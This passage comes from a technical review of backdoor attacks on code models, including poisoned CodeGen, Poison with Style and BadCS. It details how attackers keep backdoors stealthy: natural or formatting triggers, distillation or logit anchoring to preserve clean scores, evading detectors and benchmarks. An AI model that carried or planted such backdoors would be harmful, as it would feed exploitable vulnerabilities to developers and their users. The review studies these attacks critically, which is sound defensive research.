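Unsafe suggestions do harm only when developers use them. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether developers would do so, using 30 professionals and a poisoned version of CodeGen, an open model with about 6 billion weights. Ten developers had a completion tool that suggested the next piece of code, ten had a generation tool that wrote whole functions from a description, and ten had no AI tool. The researchers didn't reveal the poisoning or their interest in security. Everyone wrote code to encrypt personal data, query a database and look up an internet address. The table shows how many developers produced each weakness, with the share who had taken it from the poisoned tool in brackets.

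| Weakness | Generation tool | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database injection | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Developers with the generation tool mostly skimmed the code, checked that it worked and submitted it. Those with the completion tool often started with an example from the web. Pasting the example in never activated the backdoor, and those who typed it out already knew what they wanted to write. In a separate survey of 238 developers and students, Oh and colleagues found that respondents trusted completion tools more than generation tools, so stated trust was a poor predictor of what people accepted.

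Security expertise did not help much. None of the eight security specialists with a poisoned tool used a secure key, although most of them knew the general risks. One had already chosen a secure encryption mode but accepted the tool's insecure mode while trying to fix an unrelated error. By contrast, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants with security experience were less likely to trust and copy an assistant's output. Oh and colleagues' result comes from only eight specialists, so it is a reason not to rely on expertise, but it does not prove that expertise is useless.

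A more serious gap is that no group used a clean assistant, so the study cannot separate the effect of the poison from the effect of having any assistant. On the database task, 90% of developers without a tool wrote vulnerable code, and the poisoned suggestions did not raise that rate. The encryption and command-line results are more informative, since developers without a tool did much better on those tasks.

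Studies of ordinary code assistants disagree about how much the tools affect security. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reviews three such studies. Sandoval and colleagues found at most a 10% increase in critical security bugs, Perry and colleagues found significantly less secure code and more misplaced confidence, and Asare and colleagues found an improvement, but only on complex problems. Mousavi and colleagues then had 44 professionals complete one Java task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. Copilot helped them write working code but did not make their use of security functions significantly more secure. Although the researchers had told participants that security would be assessed, only two considered it in their prompts, and many believed that their insecure code was secure. This partly answers the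 objection that people in laboratory studies are careless because nobody has mentioned security.

A poisoned suggestion may also have to get past a reviewer. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 software engineers, found that security thinking was moving from writing code to reviewing it. If that is typical, catching unsafe code depends heavily on the reviewer, whom a poisoned summariser could also mislead. With coding agents, people probably have even fewer chances to reject a suggestion.

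### How often clean models write vulnerable code

Clean models also produce a lot of insecure code. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models tested over four years, with no improvement. The best model in the latest round, GPT-5.5, passed 68%. Veracode sells security testing, but independent studies also found frequent vulnerabilities. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) examined 81 snippets from each of seven tools and found at least one vulnerability in 73–90% of them. In *SecureForge* (2026), the vulnerability rate stayed above 13% even when the researchers asked leading models for secure code and gave them the checking software's guidelines.

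These rates range from 13% to 90% because the studies use different tasks, prompts and detection methods. The studies also concentrate on tasks where a security mistake is possible, so none measures the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) points out that tests comparing code with a list of known insecure patterns miss any weakness not on the list, and often don't check whether the code works, so a program that does nothing can pass.

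More careful tests run the code and then attack it. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six recent models this way and reports that 34.3% of results on memory-safety tasks worked but were insecure, ranging from 29% to 42% across models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of the field, reports that on BaxBench, a set of server programming tasks, attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that worked correctly.

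Unpoisoned code models often write insecure code, which helps a poisoner go unnoticed because one insecure suggestion is hardly evidence of a backdoor. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* examined failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 often copied existing project code word for word, including its vulnerability. An investigator could easily mistake the copied vulnerability for a planted payload. A reviewer of Schuster and colleagues' paper noticed that two of the three real projects used as case studies already misused encryption.

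It is tempting to conclude that a backdoor adds little, but the relevant comparison is with the clean rate of the same weakness at the same point in the code. Suppose programmers reach the trigger $N$ times. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of insecure suggestions from the poisoned and clean models, $r$ the share that programmers accept and $s$ the share that survives review. If acceptance and review work the same way for both models, the backdoor adds

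$$N\,(a-b)\,r\,s$$

vulnerabilities. For SSLv3 in the GPT-2 model, $a$ was 0.930 and $b$ was 0.022. If programmers accept 30% of the suggestions, roughly as Oh and colleagues' completion group did, and review catches nothing, 1,000 encounters produce about 272 extra vulnerabilities. If the clean model had suggested SSLv3 half the time, the same attack would add only 129. The acceptance rate comes from a different model and different tasks, so these numbers are only illustrative.

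The attacker also knows in advance which weakness to look for and, in a targeted attack, whose software contains it. But the insecure choices in these experiments are well-known mistakes, so a project that automatically checks for weak encryption or command injection has a good chance of catching them.

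## What must stay unchanged: the stealth constraints

Clean code models write insecure code so often that one bad suggestion is weak evidence of a backdoor. People can still discover a poisoned model if it scores badly on a benchmark, produces its payload for users who never used the trigger, or depends on a trigger odd enough for a colleague to question it. Researchers often use "stealth" to mean avoiding any of these kinds of detection, although an attack can avoid one and not another.

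### Four constraints

In their survey of attacks on code models, Yang and colleagues list three of the constraints. The performance-preserving requirement means the model must perform normally on inputs the attack doesn't target. The functional-preserving requirement means adding the trigger to a program must not change what the program does. The trigger must also look natural enough to get past people and automated checks. The survey doesn't list a low false activation rate. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure of that rate for models that classify ordinary text.

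| What must stay unchanged | Who would otherwise notice | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean performance | The adopter, who tests the model before choosing it | pass@1, accuracy or search quality without the trigger |
| Output on untriggered inputs | The user, who would keep running into the payload | False activation rate |
| What the triggered code does | The user or reviewer, whose program or tests would break | Same output for the same input |
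| How the triggered code looks | The reviewer who reads it, and automated checks | Share of triggers that people or tools find |

The lighthouse comment doesn't change the program's behaviour because comments aren't executed. Whether it looks natural depends on the file. It would fit in software for nautical charts but look strange in a payroll program.

Backdoor attacks on text models can replace words with synonyms or letters with look-alikes. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* notes that these methods ignore whether a program still works. Early attacks on code therefore inserted dead code, lines that never run. Later ones renamed variables or functions, which *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) says is harder for developers and static analysis tools (which check code without running it) to detect.

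*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* also tested this on people. Three hired participants searched a sample of training data for poisoned examples. They found 100% of the examples with a fixed piece of dead code after searching for 44 minutes, and 88.89% of those with varying dead code after 67 minutes. When the trigger was a set of renamed variables that differed from example to example, they found only 4.45% after 126 minutes. Three people is a very small sample, but the gap is too wide to be explained by one careless reader.

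These participants were reading training data, which a data poisoner has to get past the developer. A model poisoner can keep the training data private, so the trigger needs to look natural only where it is used, in a programmer's file or in code that the attacker submits. This constraint is therefore looser in model poisoning.

### Natural triggers and accidental activation

A trigger that blends in may also turn up by chance. Yang, Lin and colleagues showed this trade-off with two kinds of trigger for text classifiers. A rare word almost never occurs in ordinary writing, so users are unlikely to activate the backdoor by accident, but the word is easy to detect. The researchers deleted the words of a text one at a time and used a language model to measure how predictable the remaining text was. Deleting the trigger made the text far more predictable than deleting most other words did. A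 company that runs the classifier could filter out such words before they reach it.

An ordinary sentence passes that filter, but parts of it can activate the backdoor. Yang, Lin and colleagues poisoned a classifier of film reviews, using a long, bland sentence about going to see the film as the trigger. The full sentence produced the attacker's verdict on 95.97% of reviews. Three shorter versions, of the kind that real reviewers write, produced it on 94.41%, 92.65% and 39.59%, compared with 6–7% for a clean model. The poisoned model's clean accuracy was 93.41%, almost the same as the clean model's 93.46%. The backdoor did very well on the two standard measures, clean performance and attack success rate, yet ordinary reviewers would have kept activating it. The poisoned classifier responded to the trigger's words as a group, and several of them together were often enough. The researchers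 reduced the problem by also training on near-matches to the trigger with correct labels, which is easy for an attacker who controls the training.

Code has the same tension. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) rewrites code into equivalent forms that are rare in real programs, which should reduce accidental activations. The paper also hypothesises that developers and automated defences are less likely to flag rare forms. The result for rare words in text suggests the opposite, although an unusual way of writing a statement is probably less conspicuous than a word that doesn't belong in the sentence.

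Some attacks keep false activations very low. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) trained language models with 7 to 20 billion weights to leak data through their tools when certain words appeared. Single-word triggers activated falsely on 0.8–1.2% of 5,000 ordinary queries, and combinations of two or more words did so on 0.1–0.3%. The attack success rate stayed above 94%, and the models lost less than 1% of their score on a test of general conversation.

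Even with a false activation rate of 0.1%, a model that gets a million requests a day will show the payload 1,000 times a day to users who haven't used the trigger. Somebody will soon report a fair-weather comment, but most users will probably take a weak encryption setting for an ordinary mistake. The number of false activations that can go unnoticed therefore depends on how often a clean model produces the same output.

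### Why clean performance matters most in model poisoning

A data poisoner can rely on a trusted developer's reputation, but a model poisoner has to persuade people to use a model from an unknown developer. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023) describes the standard threat model, in which the attacker controls the training and the user can only test the resulting model on held-out data, examples that the model did not see in training. A model that fails this test never reaches a user or a reviewer, even if its trigger is hard to notice.

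"A normal level" needs a reference point. Researchers usually compare a poisoned model with a clean one that was otherwise trained identically. An adopter doesn't have that clean model, but can often download the original model that the attacker started from. If the fine-tuned version codes worse than the free original, the adopter needs another reason to choose it, such as a claim that it suits a particular language or style. BadCS addresses this problem with distillation, which keeps the poisoned model's behavior close to a clean model's on inputs without the trigger.

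All this assumes that people choose models for their quality, and the evidence for that is mixed. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, studied 66,909 models on Hugging Face. Compared with the bottom 80%, the most popular tenth had longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to GitHub and to papers. These features may not cause popularity, since a team that builds a good model may also document it well. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared popularity with measured quality and found that they do not always match. One German sentiment classifier ranked 12th by downloads but 266th by its score on one of the paper's test sets.

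A poisoned model with a good description could attract users despite a mediocre score, but attackers can't count on it being noticed. Wu and colleagues started with about 2.67 million public models and removed recent and very small ones. Only 7% of the remaining 967,002 had two or more likes. Good clean performance is probably necessary to win over careful organisations, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will adopt the model.

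### Poison with Style

A recent attack shows that it is possible to meet some of the four constraints without meeting the others. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf et al., 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, uses code formatting as the trigger. The attacker publishes a poisoned model and never changes anyone's prompt. Many programmers use an editor plugin that formats their code automatically, so the trigger is already in the file when the model reads it. Of the popular Python projects in the study, 68% enforced a formatting style on contributions.

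Formatting meets two of the constraints almost automatically, since it doesn't change the program's behaviour and reviewers expect to see it. The remaining constraints are clean performance and false activations. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open code model with 32 billion weights, separately for each of five weaknesses. They tested the resulting models on real Python files in which the weakness could plausibly occur, and on the HumanEval and MBPP programming problems. The table gives the share of completions with the weakness, and the pass@1 scores.

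| Weakness | Poisoned, with trigger | Poisoned, without trigger | Original, without trigger | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | | | 85.4 | 90.5 |
| Poor input validation | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 80.0 | 83.6 |
| Access to forbidden files | 64.8% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 80.5 | 84.4 |
| Command injection | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 79.9 | 80.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 95.2% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 82.9 | 83.9 |
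| Database injection | 35.3% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 73.8 | 82.0 |

For poor input validation, the model with the formatting trigger wrote vulnerable code on 90.9% of triggered prompts and 5.8% of the others. The original model's rate on the others was 3.4%, so a user without the trigger would see only slightly more vulnerable code than before. With a fixed phrase as the trigger, the rate was about the same on triggered prompts, at 90.5%, but 13.2% on the others, so formatting was the more discreet trigger in this comparison.

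Tran and colleagues' claim that results were similar for the other weaknesses is too generous. Without the trigger, the rate of cross-site scripting, which lets an outsider's program run in another visitor's browser, rose from 1.2% to 9.5%. The researchers also used the same analysis tool, CodeQL, to select vulnerable training examples and to score the results. The figures therefore measure how often the model writes code that CodeQL flags, which may differ from how often it writes code that an attacker could exploit.

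Such a common trigger also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because everyone who uses that formatting receives the vulnerable suggestions. Schuster and colleagues could restrict theirs largely to one project. For the input validation vulnerability, changing some of the formatting settings on a smaller model lowered the rate of vulnerable code only from about 97% to about 91%. The paper presents this as a test of the attack's robustness, but it also means that teams with slightly different settings would activate the backdoor.

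The paper's reported loss of clean performance does not match its own table. The abstract gives a drop of less than 5%, the introduction less than 6%, and the results section an average of 5.4%. In the table, HumanEval falls from 85.4 to between 73.8 and 82.9, an average drop of 6.0 points, and MBPP falls from 90.5 to between 80.7 and 84.4, an average drop of 7.6 points. Of the ten individual drops, two are below 5 points and four are below 6. If "%" means a share of the original score, the gap is wider, with average losses of 7.0% and 8.4%. The 5.4 figure does match one entry, the HumanEval drop for poor input validation.

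The table compares the poisoned model with the model before any fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning can lower these scores too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the poison.

In the defence tests, asking for secure code in the prompt made almost no difference, and two kinds of repair training on a smaller model still left 58–98% of triggered completions vulnerable.

### What a benchmark can show

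Would an adopter notice a loss of this size? A benchmark is a sample of all the problems that somebody might have asked, so its score contains chance error. For a model that solves a share $p$ of $N$ problems, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For HumanEval's 164 problems and a score of 85%, this gives $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 164}$, or about 2.8 points.

Suppose the original model solves 140 problems (85.4%) and the fine-tuned version solves 132 (80.5%), which matches the scores of the forbidden-files model in the table. An unpaired comparison treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of problems, so both scores contribute sampling error, and the standard error of the difference is about 4.1 points. At the usual 5% level, a gap is statistically significant only if it is about 8.1 points or more, so the observed 4.9 points could easily be due to chance.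 If the model really had become worse by 4.9 points, this comparison would detect it only about one time in five.

A paired comparison tests both models on the same problems and counts only those that one model solved and the other failed. If there are 12 such problems, and the original model solved 10 of them and the fine-tuned model 2, the drop is probably real, because two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time. If there are 40, split 24 to 16, the gap is still 8 problems, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 27% of the time. The models' total scores are the same in both cases, so the totals alone cannot show which case applies.

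*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard and found that unpaired tests typically needed 2.15 times as many problems as paired ones. An unpaired test needs about 900 problems to detect a fall from 85% to 80% four times out of five. At Kotawala's ratio, a paired test would need about 420. The ratio depends on how similarly the two models behave, and a model and its fine-tuned version probably behave more alike than most pairs.

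Adopters can also generate several answers to each problem and average the results to reduce the random variation between attempts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the smallest convincing difference on HumanEval for models that solve about half the problems. It was 11 points for an unpaired comparison, 8 for a paired one, and 2–4 for a paired one with averaging.

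For *Poison with Style*, HumanEval alone would have exposed little, since without pairing only the database-injection model's drop of 11.6 points is clearly more than chance. MBPP is more revealing because it is larger. The reported scores all fit a version with 378 problems, and at that size all five drops are too large to plausibly be chance, even without pairing. An adopter who saw only the fine-tuned model's MBPP score of 84 might have been satisfied, but running MBPP on the original model too would have given them good reason to keep it.

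Such a drop shows that the model has become worse at coding, but it is poor evidence of poisoning because careless fine-tuning could also cause it. A model that matches the original on every clean benchmark can still have a backdoor. For example, the accuracy of Khilar's small poisoned models on untriggered questions stayed at about 88%.

A larger benchmark does not solve this. More problems make the estimate of clean performance more precise, but clean performance concerns only inputs without the trigger. If a trigger occurs by chance in a share $t$ of all problems, the probability that a benchmark of $N$ problems contains it at least once is

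$$1-(1-t)^N.$$

If a trigger appears in one file in a million, a benchmark with 10,000 problems has about a 1% chance of including it. Because popular benchmarks are public, an attacker can also choose a trigger that appears in none of them, so that $t$ is zero however many problems they contain. Even if a problem does contain the trigger, unit tests will usually pass code that works but is insecure.

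Testers are more likely to find a backdoor if its trigger is common. A tester who formatted the same files in several popular styles and scanned the completions for vulnerabilities would probably have noticed the backdoor in *Poison with Style*, because the difference between styles was so large. But the tester would have to suspect formatting or routinely try many ordinary variations, and measure security as well as pass@1.

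### Backdoors that fire on the wrong trigger

Good performance on clean inputs doesn't guarantee that ordinary users won't see the payload. A July 2026 preprint on poisoned LoRA adapters describes 61 trained versions of CodeGen-350M, a code model with 350 million weights. Some versions had triggers in comments, while others had structural triggers, which are code changes that don't affect behaviour, such as a renamed variable or a few lines that never run.

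With 5% of the training data poisoned, the comment triggers had an average attack success rate of 90.7% and a false activation rate of 2.0%. A model trained on five structural triggers at once had a success rate of only 31.0%, and it produced a payload on 17.5% of ordinary inputs. Its scores on the usual quality measures were still close to the clean baseline's. It reproduced the reference code exactly in 19.0% of cases, compared with 20.0% for the baseline. A victim who ran a standard benchmark might therefore see no loss of quality, as the preprint concludes, but one who read the output would find a payload in about one completion in six. The quality test was also lenient, because only a quarter of the clean baseline's outputs were valid Python.

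More poisoned data made the comment backdoors easier to notice but no more effective. As the share of poisoned data increased from 5% to 20%, the attack success rate stayed near 91% while the false activation rate rose from 2.0% to 16.5%.

The researchers then tested five models, each trained on a single structural trigger, on the other four triggers. Three of the models produced the payload for 42–55% of inputs with these unfamiliar triggers. One of these three produced it for 63% of inputs with its own trigger and 55% of inputs with a renamed variable, a trigger absent from its training. The fourth model's rate on unfamiliar triggers was 35–55%, and the fifth's was at most 7%. The preprint's explanation is that most of these models had learned to produce the payload when code looks unusual, rather than only when one particular trigger appears.

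This explanation is plausible, but the experiment leaves gaps. The preprint gives no false activation rates for the single-trigger models, so some of the 42–55% may come from models that fire on almost any code. It attributes the fifth model's lower rate to a more distinctive trigger, but the rate could also be low because the backdoor barely works. In the same test, that model responded to its own trigger only 5% of the time, although the preprint elsewhere gives it a success rate of 55.5%.

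If the broad rule is right, the attacker has less control than the attack success rate suggests. Old or machine-generated programs contain plenty of odd names and unused lines, so their owners could set off the backdoor without the attacker's involvement. An auditor could also find the backdoor more easily, because testing the model on varied, strangely written code might reveal it even if none of that code contained the real trigger.

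It is unclear whether larger models behave this way. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* reports much lower false activation rates, but its models were at least 20 times as large and its triggers were words, so either difference could explain the result. *Poison with Style* used a large model and a trigger that isn't a word, but its untriggered prompts had no consistent formatting. The closest equivalent of the LoRA test would be to give the model code in a different popular style and count how often the backdoor activates.

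## Preserving clean performance through distillation

A model poisoner trains one network both to perform the ordinary task and to produce the payload when the trigger appears. These goals can interfere, leaving the poisoned model worse at the ordinary task than a clean one. BadCS addresses this by first training a clean model, then penalising the poisoned model when its scores on clean queries differ from the clean model's. Yang and colleagues present this in their survey as a way to meet the performance-preserving requirement. The published results partly support them. BadCS models searched about as well as clean ones, but ordinary poisoning had reduced performance only slightly, and the experiments cannot show whether distillation removed that loss or only masked it.

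### Why a backdoor can cost clean performance

Code search models learn from pairs of a question and a code snippet that answers it. To poison a pair, an attacker copies it, adds a keyword to the copied question and a trigger to the copied code, and trains the model on both versions. The trigger doesn't change what the code does, so either snippet answers either question. But the ordinary training objective counts only one snippet as correct for each question. For the clean question, it counts the clean snippet as correct and treats the poisoned copy as wrong, just like an unrelated snippet.

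Training even lowers the poisoned copy's score more strongly than an unrelated snippet's. The usual objective lowers the score of each wrong snippet in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it. If the model gives the clean snippet a probability of 0.50, the poisoned copy 0.45 and an unrelated snippet 0.05, training lowers the copy's score nine times as strongly as the unrelated snippet's. Qi and colleagues argue that the model therefore fails to learn how similar the clean and poisoned versions are, which makes it worse at search.

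They don't test this explanation separately, and the drop in search quality they measured is small. They report search quality as mean reciprocal rank, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ordinary poisoning lowered it by an average of 0.26 points on Python and 0.16 on Java. Across the 24 combinations of model, trigger and language, the largest drop was 0.97 points, and in four cases it rose slightly.

A shortage of clean data can substantially reduce a model's accuracy, because a trained model may lose part of what it had learned when it trains further on only a few examples. In *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in image and text classifiers. With only 640 images available, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94.72% to 93.58%, but it didn't fall with the full training set. With only 64 sentences available, the accuracy of a film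 review classifier fell from 93.59% to 78.91%. An attacker with plenty of clean data may therefore have little lost performance to recover.

### Soft labels and logit anchoring

Two papers from 2021 had already used a clean model to guide the training of a poisoned one, though neither worked on code. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) hid backdoors in image classifiers. The backdoors stayed inactive until someone compressed the model to run on a small device. The researchers worried that a detector might find something odd about the full-size model even while the backdoor was inactive, so they trained it on soft labels, the probabilities that a clean model gives to every class, instead of the single correct answer. They mainly wanted the model to look clean to a detector, and accuracy was a secondary concern.

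Soft labels helped poisoned models evade detection on one kind of image but made them easier to detect on another. Tian and colleagues tested a detector trained on thousands of clean and poisoned models, and measured the chance that it would rate a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. In one set of tests on photographs of everyday objects, soft labels lowered this chance from 81–88% to 52–62%. On traffic signs, they raised it from 1–31% to 58–72%. The detector had been rating those poisoned models as cleaner than the clean ones, apparently because training a model for compression distorted its ratings, and soft labels removed this accidental protection.

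Zhang and colleagues used a method they call logit anchoring. Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The attacker starts from a trained clean model and adds the backdoor while penalising the squared change in each logit on clean inputs.

This penalty has the same form as a common distillation loss, but Zhang and colleagues say anchoring is not distillation. As they use the term, distillation involves a separate, usually larger teacher, and the student does not start from the teacher's weights, whereas an anchored model starts as an exact copy of the clean one. Their mathematical argument requires this starting point because it holds only for small changes to the weights. They note that if the poisoned model starts from random weights instead, anchoring becomes distillation with the clean model as teacher.

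Zhang and colleagues found that both methods recovered most of the image classifier's lost accuracy when only 640 images were available. Anchoring reached 94.41% and distillation from a separate clean model of the same size reached 94.52%, compared with 93.58% for ordinary poisoning. Distillation did not help when the attacker had all the data and started from random weights, reaching 94.40% compared with 94.74% for ordinary poisoning. On the film reviews, anchoring recovered less than half of the loss, raising accuracy from 78.91% to 84.85%, still almost 9 points below the clean model.

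Anchoring had a clearer advantage in how closely the poisoned model agreed with the original on individual inputs. Two classifiers can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes, so a model's behaviour can change even when its benchmark score does not. The average squared distance between the poisoned and clean models' logits was 1.39 after ordinary poisoning, 0.80 after distillation and 0.36 after anchoring. A user who compared an anchored model with its original on each input would therefore find fewer differences.

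### How BadCS uses a clean teacher

BadCS first trains an ordinary search model on clean data to serve as the teacher. The student has the same architecture and trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned pairs, but it learns to reproduce scores derived from the teacher's scores instead of learning directly from the correct answers. Qi and colleagues call this distillation. They don't report starting the student from the teacher's weights, so the method probably also fits Zhang and colleagues' definition of the term, except for the teacher's size.

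Take a clean query $q$ and $m$ candidate snippets $c_1$ to $c_m$. Write $f(q, c_j)$ for the teacher's score for a snippet and $f'(q, c_j)$ for the student's. The penalty for this query is the mean squared error between the two sets of scores:

$$L_{\text{clean}}(q) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(f(q,c_j) - f'(q,c_j)\right)^2.$$

Suppose the teacher scores three snippets at 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the student scores them at 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The differences are 0.10, −0.05 and −0.05. Their squares are 0.0100, 0.0025 and 0.0025, and the penalty is the mean of these squares, 0.005. The student ranks the snippets in the same order as the teacher, so a user would see no difference. Training still moves the student's scores closer to the teacher's, because the penalty is zero only when the scores match exactly.

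Distillation should ease the conflict between a clean snippet and its poisoned copy. The teacher was never trained to respond to the trigger, so it should give the two versions similar scores for a clean question. Training the student to match those scores doesn't push the versions apart.

For queries that contain the attacker's keyword, Qi and colleagues re-weight the teacher's scores in favour of snippets with the trigger, and the student learns these altered scores. Heavier re-weighting made the attack more successful but slightly lowered clean search quality. BadCS also deliberately pairs queries with code that does not answer them in its poisoned examples. Because the query and code share no meaning, the student has to rely on the link between keyword and trigger.

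The clean part of the method is standard. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey of text search, lists squared error between teacher and student relevance scores as one of the usual distillation losses.

### Results on four search models

Qi and colleagues attacked a recurrent network, a small Transformer and two pre-trained models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which is similar to CodeBERT but also uses information about how data moves through a program. They trained each model on Python and Java with three kinds of trigger: a renamed function, a fixed piece of dead code and dead code that varied between examples. To measure success, they took the snippet that ranked 500th for a query, added the trigger, and checked whether it reached the top five once the query contained the keyword.

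It did so in 91.46–100% of cases on Python and 80.93–100% on Java. The baseline, ordinary poisoning based on the method of Wan and colleagues, never exceeded 9.22%. That baseline looks weak, since Wan and colleagues had reached 73% on a recurrent network in a different set-up. The comparison also favours BadCS because its attacker controls the training, which a data poisoner does not.

The table gives mean reciprocal rank on clean queries, averaged over the three triggers, and the range of attack success rates for BadCS.

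| Language and model | Clean model | Ordinary poisoning | BadCS | BadCS attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, recurrent network | 59.01 | 58.68 | 59.93 | 99.55–99.71% |
| Python, Transformer | 65.36 | 64.78 | 65.57 | 100% |
| Python, CodeBERT | 84.48 | 84.40 | 84.89 | 97.55–98.15% |
| Python, GraphCodeBERT | 85.67 | 85.62 | 86.09 | 91.46–92.25% |
| Java, recurrent network | 58.84 | 58.85 | 60.11 | 98.49–98.82% |
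| Java, Transformer | 65.94 | 65.63 | 65.71 | 99.75–100% |
| Java, CodeBERT | 84.41 | 84.36 | 84.65 | 93.58–95.66% |
| Java, GraphCodeBERT | 85.54 | 85.24 | 86.09 | 80.93–83.10% |

On average, BadCS models scored 0.49 points above the clean models on Python and 0.46 points above them on Java, on a 100-point scale. Qi and colleagues write these gains as percentages, but as shares of the clean models' scores they are about 0.67% and 0.62%. The Transformer on Java was the only model that stayed below its clean counterpart.

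Gains this small are hard to separate from chance. The paper does not report how much scores vary across repeated training runs, and it uses the same clean score as the reference for all three triggers. If that one clean model happened to perform badly, all three comparisons would favour BadCS. Another experiment by Qi and colleagues gives a rough idea of the noise. When they changed only the keyword, using words that occur in 0.1% to 9.9% of queries, the clean scores of the recurrent network and the Transformer moved by 0.2 to 0.4 points. The recurrent network's gains of 0.9 and 1.3 points are well above that. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT gained 0.2 to 0.6 points, which is less convincing, although they improved with every trigger in both languages.

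An adopter would have had no reason to reject any of these models for poor search quality. But the same is true of most of the models with ordinary poisoning, which lost even less quality. In these experiments, BadCS affected the attack's success much more than it affected whether anyone would notice a loss of quality.

Qi and colleagues also report no rate of false activations, which in code search would mean that a snippet with the trigger rises in the ranking for a query without the keyword. Their clean search scores could not reveal this problem because they measured them before adding triggers to the test collection.

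### How much the distillation contributes

An ablation removes parts of a method to see what each part contributes. Qi and colleagues ran one on the recurrent network and the Transformer, with the fixed piece of dead code as the trigger. Each cell below gives mean reciprocal rank on clean queries, with the attack success rate in brackets.

| Training | Recurrent, Python | Transformer, Python | Recurrent, Java | Transformer, Java |
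|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 59.01 | 65.36 | 58.84 | 65.94 |
| Ordinary poisoning | 58.72 (0.04%) | 65.04 (0.02%) | 58.72 (0.16%) | 65.56 (0.10%) |
| With selected examples only | 58.09 (92.90%) | 65.08 (99.96%) | 58.06 (94.89%) | 65.11 (97.86%) |
| With distillation only | 59.80 (100%) | 65.32 (100%) | 60.01 (99.98%) | 65.80 (100%) |
| Both (BadCS) | 59.87 (99.71%) | 65.53 (100%) | 60.17 (98.68%) | 65.82 (100%) |

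Selecting the examples was enough to make the attack work, but it left the models 0.3 to 0.9 points worse at search than clean ones, probably because the selected pairs teach the model to match questions with code that doesn't answer them. Adding distillation to the selected examples raised search quality by 0.45 to 2.11 points. Distillation therefore matters more in BadCS than the small drop in performance from ordinary poisoning would suggest, because it also has to make up for the damage from the selected examples.

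Distillation helped the recurrent network much more than the Transformer. With distillation alone, the Transformer ended slightly below the clean model in both languages. The ablation does not cover CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT, the two better models.

In the table, "distillation" covers several changes made at once. A penalty makes the student copy the teacher on clean queries, the student learns re-weighted scores for queries with the keyword, and it no longer trains on the ordinary objective. The jump in attack success from almost 0% to almost 100% most likely comes from the re-weighting. It can hardly come from the clean-query penalty, which never involves the keyword. The rise in search quality most likely comes from that penalty, but Qi and colleagues never tested it alone, so the ablation cannot confirm this.

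*Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024) tested distillation alone as a way to preserve clean performance in a poisoned image-captioning model. The attack was meant to insert a fixed text into the caption when a small pattern appeared in the image. After ordinary poisoning, the text appeared in captions for 99.9% of images with the pattern, but also for 62.7% of images without it. Adding a penalty for departing from the clean model's outputs on clean images reduced both false activations and attack success to zero.

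Training a model to imitate a clean one can thus remove a backdoor along with its side effects, and the researchers needed further components to restore it. Their full method kept attack success at 99.9% with no false activations on the same set of images. The poisoned model's captions scored 115.0 on a measure of agreement with human captions, against 113.5 for the clean model. On two other sets, the poisoned model scored 93.0 against the clean model's 95.2, and 135.1 against 134.7. As with BadCS, the poisoned model sometimes scored slightly above the clean one.

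### A missing control

When a poisoned model beats a clean one, there is reason to question the comparison. For the recurrent network on Python, ordinary training gave a search quality of 59.01 on clean data and 58.72 on poisoned data, while distillation on poisoned data gave 59.80. Qi and colleagues did not train a student distilled on clean data alone, which would have completed the comparison. If that student had scored 60.09, the backdoor would have lowered search quality by 0.29 points with either kind of training. In that case, distillation would have hidden the loss by improving the model in general, but would not have prevented it.

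There is good reason to expect distillation to improve performance generally. In self-distillation, where the teacher and student have the same architecture, students sometimes outperform their teachers. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) points out that one would expect little benefit, since the teacher has no more capacity than the student. The title of *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) gives one explanation. Label smoothing trains a model on targets that give the correct answer slightly less than full credit and spread the remainder over the other answers. A teacher does this differently for each example, giving more credit to answers that are nearly right.

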